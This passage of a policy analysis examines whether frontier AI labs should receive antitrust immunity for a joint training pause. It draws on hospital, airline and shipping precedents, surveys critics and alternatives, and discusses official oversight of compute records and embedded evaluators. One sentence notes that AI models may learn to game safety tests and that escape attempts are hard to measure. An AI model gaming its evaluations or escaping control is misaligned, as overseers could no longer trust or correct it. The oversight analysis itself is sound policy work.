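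Some of the other improvements may have little to do with Ballad. Smoking during pregnancy fell from about a quarter of mothers to 8.9% in ten years in Ballad's Tennessee counties, but it also fell from 22.6% to 8.0% in similar counties elsewhere. Meanwhile, the share of patients willing to recommend Ballad's hospitals fell from 73.7% to 60.5%.

The FTC's staff also doubt that hospitals need certificates to survive. In the last four such mergers they investigated, including Ballad's, they thought the hospitals had enough money to continue independently. In June, Adams (2026) reported in *State report lists Carilion, LewisGale and Ballad facilities among 13 rural hospitals* that a Virginia study had listed Ballad facilities among 13 rural hospitals still in danger of closing, despite the merger.

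Tennessee also employs an outside monitor. The COPA Monitor's *Certificate Of Public Advantage Monitor Annual Report* (2026) shows that Ballad met its price limits, and that 10 of its 18 target quality measures were better than the baseline while seven were worse. But from 2019 to 2024, Ballad's investment in buildings and equipment was only 77% of depreciation, against an average of 103% at large rural systems in 2019–2023. That looks like the problem in the model, although Ballad spent much more in 2025. The monitor relies heavily on Ballad's data and internal auditors, but he checks the auditors' working papers, and the state refused to count about $1 million of Ballad's claimed spending.

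In spring 2026, Tennessee's legislature voted to end all this supervision except the price limits. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2414* (2026), Ballad's certificate expires on 30 June 2028. The attorney general then enforces the price limits for up to five more years, or until a new hospital opens nearby. In a letter sent before the final vote, the FTC (2026) said that losing supervision without gaining new competition would in many ways be "the worst possible outcome for patients". SuperTalk 92.9's *Ballad Health COPA moves closer to being dissolved* reports that the House added an exemption that makes it easier to open a competing hospital, and that the bill went to the governor. It is unclear whether anyone will build one.

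### Airlines: approval first

International airlines have had supervised immunity since 1993, when the US Department of Transportation allowed Northwest and KLM to set fares and schedules together. Airlines must apply in a public proceeding, where competitors and the Justice Department can object. If an agreement would substantially reduce competition, the airlines must show that it meets a serious transport need or brings important public benefits, and that no less restrictive arrangement could do the same.

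The effect on fares depends on the route. A passenger flying from Omaha to Leipzig may need two airlines. If each sets its part of the fare separately, each adds a markup without considering how many passengers the other will lose. Partners that set one fare together have a reason to charge less. But if both partners fly nonstop from Chicago to Frankfurt, the agreement removes a competitor on that route.

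Economists disagree about how much immunity contributes to lower fares. Jan Brueckner and Tom Whalen found in 2000 that alliance partners charged about 25% less for trips using two airlines than unallied airlines did. They also estimated that fares rose about 5% on routes between hubs where partners had previously competed, but this increase was not statistically significant. William Gillespie and Oliver Richard, economists at the Justice Department, later found that airlines could offer the cheaper connecting fares without immunity, and that nonstop transatlantic fares were higher where fewer independent airlines competed. If they are right, passengers on nonstop routes lost competition for a benefit that connecting passengers could have had without immunity.

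The department does use its power to demand changes. In 2002 it told American Airlines and British Airways to give up 224 weekly take-off and landing slots at London Heathrow, and they abandoned their application for immunity. In 2010 it approved a later application in return for only four daily pairs of slots, although the Justice Department had warned that fares on some routes could rise by as much as 15%.

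The Department of Transportation can also withdraw immunity. In September 2025 it ordered Delta and Aeromexico to end their joint venture, mainly because Mexico had restricted access to Mexico City's airport. An appeals court paused the order that November. The department generally gives immunity only to airlines from countries that open their markets to American carriers, so it has a diplomatic reason to approve alliances as well as a duty to protect passengers.

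### Ocean carriers: file and wait

Shipping companies need much less from their regulator to get immunity. Under the Shipping Act of 1984, they file an agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission, which publishes a notice. The agreement normally takes effect after 45 days and is then exempt from antitrust law. The commission can ask questions, which restarts the waiting period. To block an agreement for reducing competition, it has to persuade a federal court that the agreement is likely to unreasonably raise costs or cut service.

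In October 2013 the three largest container lines filed a plan to share ships on the main routes between Asia, Europe and America. The commission let it take effect in March 2014. China's competition authority, which unlike the commission had a veto, rejected the plan that June, and the companies dropped it.

Today's shipping alliances are a closer analogy to an AI pause than hospitals are, because their members agree on how many ships to run and can cancel sailings together. When freight rates rose several-fold during the pandemic, the Biden administration blamed the alliances' market power. The commission investigated, attributed the increase to consumer demand and congested ports, and found the market competitive. Both explanations are plausible, and it is hard to tell how much the exemption added to prices. The European Union let its exemption for such alliances expire in April 2024.

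Under the Schiff-Banks bill, as under the Shipping Act, the government would have to sue to stop an agreement. But the bill has no waiting period or public notice, so officials would have less chance to object than the maritime commission does.

### What separated better supervision from worse

Benefis's supervisors capped its revenue, which they could audit and the hospital could not easily move elsewhere. By contrast, MaineHealth could raise prices at another hospital, and Ballad could earn points for submitting data. A pause needs terms as clear as a revenue cap that specify which training runs stop, on what date, and what evidence will allow them to restart.

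Supervision also requires people to carry it out. Soon after West Virginia approved a hospital merger in 2016, its legislature halved the supervising authority's funding, removed the board that had approved the merger and cut the staff who had evaluated it, even though the authority still had a duty to supervise. An AI office that depends on yearly appropriations could be weakened in the same way, so any fees from the labs should go into a fund that the legislature cannot easily divert.

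The supervised companies helped end supervision in Montana and North Carolina. A lawyer who oversaw Benefis for Montana told the FTC that "the political pressure is considerable". Outsiders who can sue help resist that pressure. When South Carolina tried to extend Palmetto's old certificate to cover the purchase of more hospitals, a competitor sued, and a state court ruled that the extension went beyond the purpose of the law. Smaller AI developers would need a similar right to challenge a pause, and enough public information to use it.

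An expiry date helps only if competition can return when the immunity ends. Maine's certificate expired after six years, as planned, after which the merged group had neither a regulator nor its old competitor. An airline alliance is easier to end, because the partners still have their own aircraft, staff and brands.

### How far the comparison holds for a pause

A 90-day pause is much easier to undo than a hospital merger. On 30 May the four labs would still be separate companies, and each could restart its own training. If the state abolished its AI office in April, the labs would lose their immunity and have to compete again, whereas Ballad would remain a monopoly if its state supervision ended. But a small developer could run out of money during the pause and not come back. Renewal is a larger worry, because four labs that extended a pause every 90 days for three years would have something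 close to a permanent cartel.

However, ending the immunity on time may not protect the public. A return to competition would be good news in the hospital industry, but in AI it could mean that four companies resume training before anyone has repaired the fault. An expiry date limits how much a pause can harm subscribers, but reaching that date doesn't show that the danger has passed.

Safety is also much harder to measure than prices. An official can count the days and inspect data-centre logs, but cannot observe an attack that never happened. The official can also check whether the repaired model now passes the test. That check is useful, but it provides little evidence about dangers the test does not cover. Tennessee's scoring illustrates the risk that an office unable to measure safety will instead check whether the reports arrived.

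The hospital research also suggests that labs would shift their efforts to whatever the agreement leaves out. If the agreement stops only training runs above a compute threshold, labs could move their engineers to smaller runs and better algorithms. Kaplan predicted a similar shift towards reinforcement learning if the labs capped loss. The supervisor should therefore track how much the models improve during the pause, as well as how much compute the labs use.

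An AI supervisor would find it easier to detect cheating than a hospital supervisor does. Nobody inside a merged hospital gains by reporting that it has broken its price cap, but each lab in a pause would want to know if another was secretly training, and would have every reason to tell the supervisor. That incentive helps to catch a lab that cheats on the others, but it does not help if all four like the pause because it saves them money.

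The consequences of mistakes would also differ. In the earlier illustration, an unnecessary 90-day pause costs subscribers $60 million. If the supervisor wrongly dismissed a real danger, and the model then helped somebody shut down hospitals or a power grid, the harm could be far greater. That risk is a reason to let a pause start on fairly limited evidence, but a poor reason to let it continue, because a large enough imagined disaster could justify any delay. An official could confirm the pause within 48 hours of a failed test and then require fresh evidence every 30 days to keep it in force.

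## Why do enforcers and critics reject an exemption, and what would they have instead?

Opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI labs include the chairman of the FTC, a presidential adviser who wants little new AI regulation, a senator who wants much more, and writers who think the industry should not police itself. They agree that rival labs should not get immunity to set a common pace, but they disagree about the alternative. Some would let each lab set its own pace and make it pay for any harm it causes. Others would have officials explain what is already legal, or have the government order dangerous work to stop.

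### Rules for newcomers, a truce for the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, objects to the labs asking for an exemption and new regulation together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported his remarks at Georgetown University on 15 September. Companies that make both requests, he said, want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the administration made much the same complaint when it called the labs' request "moat-digging", as Law360 reported. (In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out.)

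The four labs are asking for an exemption and new rules, which together would protect them from competition more than either would alone. If they get the exemption and pause for 90 days, but Congress passes no new rules, any developer that did not sign can use that time to keep training and try to catch up. If Congress requires expensive audits but grants no exemption, newcomers face higher costs, but the four leaders still have to race each other. If the labs get both, newcomers find it harder to catch up and the leaders can stop racing.

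From 1971 to 1975, the Civil Aeronautics Board let American, TWA and United jointly cut flights on some coast-to-coast routes, with antitrust immunity. Passengers who disliked the result could not switch to a new competitor, because the Board let no new airline join the main long-distance carriers in the forty years before deregulation in 1978.

A sincere safety policy would need the same two parts, which weakens Ferguson's argument. A pause does little good if a fifth developer can meanwhile train a model that breaks into defended networks, so somebody has to bind that developer too. The combination is therefore weak evidence of the labs' motives, and the terms would be better evidence. A $5 million audit costs a lab with $5 billion in revenue 0.1% of it, but costs a startup with $50 million 10%. A legislature can avoid that by sparing small companies its strictest duties, as California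 did. Sparing newcomers from a pause is harder, because a small company can also train a dangerous model.

The Schiff-Banks bill contains the exemption without new regulation, so Ferguson's objection applies to the labs' combined requests rather than to the bill by itself. Some officials want the opposite, regulation without an exemption. According to Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to legislate on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition. Attorneys general can bring antitrust cases themselves, so the labs have to take their view seriously whatever Washington decides.

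### "Agree not to build it"

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI czar until March, thinks the labs should slow down if they want to and ask for nothing in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is "for you to agree not to ...".

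If Sacks meant that the two companies should agree with each other, Section 1 may forbid what he recommended. If he meant that each should decide alone, he did not answer the labs' point that pausing alone mostly lets someone else take the lead.

Amodei had named METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as a group that could work inside the labs. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", in a passage quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He added that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to control the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Doubts about METR's independence are a good reason not to let it decide when four companies must stop, but a weaker reason to reject supervision by a public official, who could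 have somebody else repeat METR's tests.

Two Republican senators took a similar position on the day Ferguson spoke. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reposts Politico's account of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status" and said that companies should stop if they think they are about to destroy the world. Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. Antitrust bills normally go through the Judiciary Committee, so opposition there could matter more than opposition elsewhere.

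Hawley does want more regulation. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). At a hearing on 30 September, he also promised a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Sacks, by contrast, argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs.

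Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so people injured by a defective program do not have to prove that its maker was careless.

Liability has an advantage over a joint pause because it requires no agreement between labs that anyone could challenge. Each lab chooses its own precautions and pays for its own mistakes. This works well for harms that a company can afford. But if a lab worth $500 billion builds a model that could do $5 trillion of damage, the most it can lose is a tenth of the harm. The lab then has too little reason to be careful, so liability is weakest for the disasters that a pause is supposed to prevent.

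Mark Zuckerberg's position is close to Sacks's. Meta's chief executive said each AI company is responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He cited liability and competition as reasons not to join the others. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the subscribers suing Meta's four rivals make the same argument. Zuckerberg's refusal means an exemption alone would not produce a pause at every frontier AI company.

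### Who should set the pace?

Other critics accept that AI may need to slow down but do not want its makers in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincerely worried but thinks the worry comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since the company did not postpone its plans to go public. He also observes that Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

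Karpf's best argument is that embedded AI evaluators would lack the legal backing of the government supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei compares them. Banks let those supervisors in because the law requires it and because they face large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the lab's engineers earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and if they earn the same, the money will come from the lab's investors. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

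Embedded evaluators are not enough to justify a decision to restrain competition, even though Anthropic could defend them well by replying that it offered this access before any law required it, and that an imperfect evaluator inside the company learns more than an official who waits for quarterly reports. Karpf's objection is close to the Court's reasoning about unsupervised wine prices in *Midcal*. It therefore counts heavily against the Schiff-Banks bill, which does not require anyone to review the labs' notice, and much less against immunity that depends on a public official's approval.

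Hanley and Rao, who called the request for an exemption a ruse, propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Their plan assumes that the labs can talk about safety without an exemption, which is a sound assumption for most subjects. Trade associations regularly bring competitors together under well-known precautions: an antitrust lawyer approves the agenda and stays in the room, somebody keeps minutes, nobody mentions prices or launch dates, and an outsider collects any sensitive figures and shares only the totals.

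Four labs could design their hacking test at such a meeting, but they could not safely agree there to a 90-day stop, because these precautions control what rivals learn from each other and do not make an agreement to restrain output legal. Structured talks are therefore a good answer to Amodei's request for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, but they do not resolve the question of a joint pause.

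Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticizes President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation and, just as strongly, the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf cites Lina Khan's argument that the FTC, which she led until Ferguson took over in January 2025, could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm.

Under Ferguson the FTC has begun to do some of this. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents, as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such an investigation can establish whether a company misled its customers about safety. But it usually starts after something has gone wrong, and it does not assure a lab that its rivals will slow down too.

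### Is existing law enough?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most respondents to the Chamber's November survey of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption for competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. Respondents could answer that no exemption is needed because existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation, or that an exemption or guidance is needed because such agreements are risky whatever their motive. The report quotes the replies without names and gives no tally.

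The respondents had quite different reasons:

- One thought that the developers had already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public, and preferred regulation before release.
- Another conceded that legal uncertainty could discourage useful cooperation, but did not want to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". This respondent suggested a standard-setting organisation.
- A third warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.
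- A fourth expected Congress to write a poor exemption, but also had little confidence in today's antitrust agencies.
- At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

One respondent challenged the view that existing law is enough, doubting that agencies or courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, because the Supreme Court seems to have ruled that out in *Professional Engineers*. If that is right, a court cannot distinguish a good pause from a bad one by how much danger each prevents. The same respondent preferred guidance to an exemption, mainly because officials can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Officials can use guidance to tell the labs what they will tolerate, but guidance cannot overrule the Supreme Court, so a subscriber who sues the labs can still rely on *Professional Engineers*.

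The survey therefore supports the case against a broad exemption for safety work more strongly than it supports the legality of a joint pause. Several of the remedies the experts suggest, such as a standard-setting organisation, suit shared tests much better than a 90-day pause.

### Does fear of antitrust law really stop safety work?

Felstead claims in Lawfare that the mere perception of antitrust risk deters cautious companies. This is hard to check, because legal advice is confidential and outsiders mostly see the cooperation that went ahead.

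The most specific evidence that antitrust law deters labs from coordinating is Chris Meserole's testimony that members of the Frontier Model Forum had not discussed how to counter distillation. Labs lose money when a rival copies their models, so they had a strong commercial reason to discuss it, and fear of antitrust law explains why they didn't more easily than competition between them does. But Meserole has a stake in the outcome, as do the advisers to the Schiff-Banks bill's sponsors, who make similar claims.

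OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, so antitrust fear does not stop all cooperation. But they tested only public models, which carried little legal risk. The talks that OpenAI held with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026, without waiting for an exemption, are better evidence. If the labs' lawyers feared antitrust law as much as the labs' supporters suggest, they would probably have objected to the talks, or at least to discussing them in public.

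The expected damages may not be large enough to frighten a frontier lab. In the earlier illustration, a 90-day pause exposes the four labs to $180 million in trebled damages. If they had a one-in-ten chance of losing and expected to spend $20 million on lawyers, the expected cost would be:

0.1 × $180 million + $20 million = $38 million

Companies that spend billions of dollars on computing could afford that. If subscribers lost ten times as much, the figure would be $200 million, still affordable for a company that believes it is preventing a catastrophe. Executives may worry more about years of discovery into their emails and about criminal charges, since the Sherman Act allows up to ten years in prison. The Justice Department probably wouldn't prosecute a public safety pause, but a general counsel has to consider even a small risk of prison.

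Antitrust law probably discourages some useful cooperation, especially where the rules are unclear. There is much weaker evidence that it is the main reason the labs have not paused. An exemption would remove the legal obstacle, but the labs would still disagree about whether to coordinate, have no tested way to verify a pause, and each lose sales by stopping.

### What each alternative leaves open

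The alternatives to an exemption differ most in whom they would stop from suing over the four-lab pause.

| Alternative | Federal antitrust case | Private or state antitrust case | What else remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New collaboration guidelines | Less likely if the pause fits them | Still possible | A later administration can withdraw them |
| Business review letter | Unlikely while the letter stands | Still possible | The department can change its mind |
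| Liability for harm | No joint pause to challenge | No joint pause to challenge | Labs keep racing |
| Legal duty to stop | No agreement to challenge | No agreement to challenge | Congress must pass it, and officials must apply it well |

The 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors would not have protected the pause even if the agencies had kept them. They offered a safety zone to collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and another to joint research that left at least three comparable independent research efforts. Neither covered agreements that are illegal per se. The four leading labs would have easily exceeded 20%, and a plaintiff would have argued that their pause was illegal per se.

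Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the FTC's withdrawal of those guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department invited comments on a replacement, and in November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance. New guidelines could help a great deal with milder forms of coordination. For example, the agencies could say that labs may test each other's unreleased models if the testers don't share the results with colleagues who plan their own lab's releases. But the agencies are unlikely to approve a joint pause while Ferguson chairs the FTC.

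Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Lau and colleagues report that in early October Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That assessment could change the administration's view of a pause, although the White House has so far relied on voluntary measures by individual companies.

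### A letter from the Justice Department

To get a business review letter on a particular agreement, the labs would describe in writing what they propose to do and supply any documents the Justice Department requested. The department could then reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it might, or that it declines to say. It considers only proposed conduct, so a letter could not clear talks that the labs have already held. It also publishes the request and its answer, which would give the public more information than the secret notice in the Schiff-Banks bill.

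Such a letter would help most by reducing the risk of prison. The department says in its rules that it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared, provided the company disclosed everything in its request.

Letters often take months, but the department can issue them faster. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On 4 April the department cleared five medical distributors to work with FEMA on supplies of protective equipment. The four labs could ask in January about a pause that might begin in March, so the department's speed matters less to them than its willingness to issue a letter.

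The department approved plans to exchange information about cyber threats in 2000 and 2014. Approving an agreement to stop training would be a much bolder step, and officials who share the Chamber respondent's doubts might refuse to weigh safety at all.

A favourable letter also may not last. In 2015 the department cleared a patent policy of the IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standard. Five years later, under a different administration, it withdrew much of its support in a second letter. A 90-day pause could be over before such a reversal, but an agreement that might trigger pauses over several years would be exposed to every change of government in that time.

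The larger gap in a letter's protection is private suits. A letter does not bind subscribers or state attorneys general, and the published request would give them a description of the agreement. If the judge allowed it, the labs could show the letter to a jury as evidence of good faith, but good faith is not a defence to price-fixing or output limits. The labs should probably still request a letter, because asking about a definite agreement would test their claim that antitrust law is what holds them back, and the answer would be public either way.

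### A legal duty to stop

If Congress required labs by law to stop after a failed test, subscribers would have no agreement between labs to challenge in court. In the running example, the statute would require the first lab to stop on 1 March and report the failure. An agency could then order the other three to stop if their models posed the same danger. It could also order Meta to stop, which no voluntary agreement can do.

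One version is Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a more flexible one, in which companies would face incentives based on how risky their AI is. A company could reduce its assessed risk by using safer algorithms, even if they were ten times less efficient, and could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that judging risk is subjective, so malicious or incompetent officials could do more damage under this system than under a simpler one.

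That flexibility could bring back the antitrust problem. The AI Futures Project expects companies to coordinate on the less efficient algorithms. If the law merely encourages this and the companies agree among themselves which algorithms to give up, a subscriber can again challenge their agreement. Similarly, if an agency ordered a 90-day stop and the labs privately agreed to extend it to 120 days, they would have no protection for the last 30.

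The companies ordered to stop could also sue the agency. A startup might argue that its model resembles the failed one only superficially, and a judge might suspend the order while deciding. A two-month suspension would defeat most of the purpose of a 90-day stop.

Ferguson's objection also applies to a mandate, and more strongly, because newcomers could not opt out by declining to sign. The mandate's rules should therefore depend on what a model can do, not on whether its developer can afford a large compliance department. The labs will try to influence those rules, and *Noerr-Pennington* lets them do so jointly.

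Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes, which improves the chances of an AI law. But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Until a bill becomes law, a lab that wants its rivals to stop too has to either persuade them without making an agreement or make an agreement and risk a lawsuit.

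## Could immunity be the price of government oversight of the labs?

Congress could offer the labs antitrust immunity for a joint pause in exchange for giving a public official the access needed to supervise it. Labs that want to slow down together would then have a reason to open their records, and the government would learn more about frontier models than federal law now lets it demand. But if the official's only power were over the immunity, the official could not force the labs to pause, and withdrawing the immunity would send them back to competing.

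### What the official would need to see

To approve the four-lab agreement in January, the official has to know whether its hacking test finds dangerous models and passes safe ones. That takes results from many models, including those the labs use only internally, since a lab's engineers may work with its strongest model long before customers get it. The labs can give outsiders access to these models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit, access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

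Government supervisors would need more than published reports. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An official deciding whether three other labs must stop would want to know about that kind of disagreement.

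Once the pause starts, the official also needs nearly complete compute records. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 calculations, and one lab owns a million chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second.

- In 90 days, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 calculations.
- To reach 10^26 in that time, the lab needs about 32,000 chips.
- That is 3.2% of its chips.

The official would have to account for about 97% of the lab's computing to rule out a secret training run. The same chips also serve customers, and reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing answers, so training and serving customers can look alike from outside the building. The official would need records of individual jobs and the right to inspect a sample of them.

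Somebody then has to interpret this information. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying safety claims before the labs make any claims precise enough to verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on the existing tests may have learned to game them. The hacking test is easier to interpret, because a model either breaks into the network or doesn't. An official could supervise a pause that depends on such a test much sooner than one that depends on a general judgement of a model's safety.

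### Where the official's view ends

This supervision would give the official considerable access to the labs, but only for the purposes of the agreement. The official could ask how a model did on the hacking test and what each large cluster of chips was used for in March, but would have no reason to ask whether a chatbot harms teenagers, where the training data came from, or whether a lab should release a model it finished in December. Labs that didn't sign the agreement would have no obligations to the official.

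How long the access lasts depends on the agreement. If the labs sign only after a failure, the official may lose access on 30 May, when the pause ends. A standing three-year agreement requires somebody to watch for failures throughout, and lets the official follow each new generation of models. The government should therefore want a standing agreement, even if no pause ever happens under it.

Suppose the official learns in April that one lab's model is far more dangerous than the hacking test suggested. The official can approve a longer pause if the labs ask for one. If they don't ask, the official can only threaten to withdraw the immunity, and a lab that wants to resume training would welcome that. The official would need a separate legal power to keep the lab from training, and Congress could create that power without granting any antitrust immunity.

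### The review before release

The government already has access to some models without offering immunity. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

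This would help a supervisor of the four-lab pause, because the NSA would already have hacking tests and people who can run them. The law firm DWT (2026) points to more expertise at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones.

But the review comes too late for a pause in training, which has to start while the dangerous model is still under development. Developers can ask earlier whether a model is likely to count as covered, but nobody can require them to. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed to cut the 90-day period in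 an earlier draft to 14 days, so at least part of the industry sees access as a burden.

The smallest useful version of the trade would cover only government access to models. Just Security describes labs that might willingly give the government more than 30 days of access, or let it test models at earlier stages, if their rivals did the same. A joint promise to do this could break antitrust law by delaying releases. Congress could exempt such promises on condition that the government actually receives the models. Labs would release models somewhat later, the government would have more time to test them, and no official would have to decide how fast AI should develop.

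### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the order asks. In September, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, who would check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Its six members work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. One of its conditions for independence is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates.

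Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can redact non-public information. METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The first report under these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

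That is a legitimate reason, since the redacted material would be useful to a rival. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A public official with a legal right to the full file could read that evidence and reach a different conclusion.

As Karpf objected, these evaluators lack the legal backing of the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to. Regulators can order a bank to change what it does, and a bank can show examiners privileged documents and still withhold them from people who sue it. AI labs have no such protection, so a lab that gives its lawyers' memos to an AI official may later have to give them to subscribers who sue it.

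Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly wrong because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR's dissent about the early-warning threshold is some evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic in public, but no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a report it disliked.

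Even bank supervisors sometimes see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unaddressed warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as its peers. An official with full access to the AI labs could make the same mistake, particularly if every warning risked ending a pause that both the official and the labs wanted to continue.

Anthropic already voluntarily provides a broader view of the company than the supervisor of a pause would strictly need. Immunity could add a legal right to inspect, an official who can read what the public can't, and access at other labs that sign. It could also keep that access in place if a company stopped volunteering it.

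### How much would the labs pay?

The labs have done a lot without immunity. Besides the talks OpenAI acknowledged in September, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra notes. On 29 September both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", so it is presumably not legally binding.

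So the government would get very little oversight in exchange for immunity that covers only talks. Immunity for a signed pause is much more valuable to the labs, because the terms that make a pause credible also help a plaintiff prove it exists. The government also has more reason to look inside the labs, because a pause restrains competition more than talks do. The best argument for trading immunity for oversight is that the labs' willingness to accept oversight should rise with the government's need for access.

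Some labs might accept oversight without immunity. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing of large models by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. It would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic has published a legislative proposal along these lines, and if it means this, Congress could ask for the testing without offering immunity in return. A company that rejects coordination, like Meta, has no use for the immunity and would not open its records to get it.

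Oversight would also create a risk of leaks, because an office that supervised four competing labs would hold secrets from all of them. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models, and in May they tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes nobody got sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A government office would face the same attackers, and some of its staff would later want jobs at a lab.

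### One lab stays out

Suppose Meta is two months behind the other four and keeps training while they pause. If it progresses at its usual speed for 90 days, it will be a month ahead of them when the pause ends. The four would foresee this in January and might not sign.

The labs could add an exit clause that ends the pause if an outsider's model catches up with theirs. This would make them more willing to sign, but it would also cancel the pause just as another company's model reached the level they were worried about. Somebody would also have to measure the outsider's progress, and the official has no right to inspect a company that did not join.

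The government could make membership more attractive, for instance by preferring members when it buys AI services. That would pressure companies to join a restraint they may sincerely think is unwise, and it would strengthen the complaint that the leading labs want to shut out competitors. If the danger is so serious that every lab has to stop, Congress should require them to. A supervised agreement makes more sense when most of the leading labs are willing and a pause without the rest would still be useful. Such a pause could, for example, give the first lab's engineers time to explain the fault to the others.

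### Would the government want the job?

The administration does not currently seem interested in trading immunity for oversight. It has refused to consider mandatory licensing, dismissed the labs' request for an exemption, and praised the companies for policing themselves. Doing nothing is also much easier for an official than approving a pause, which would have to be defended to the companies' investors and to voters who had been promised faster AI.

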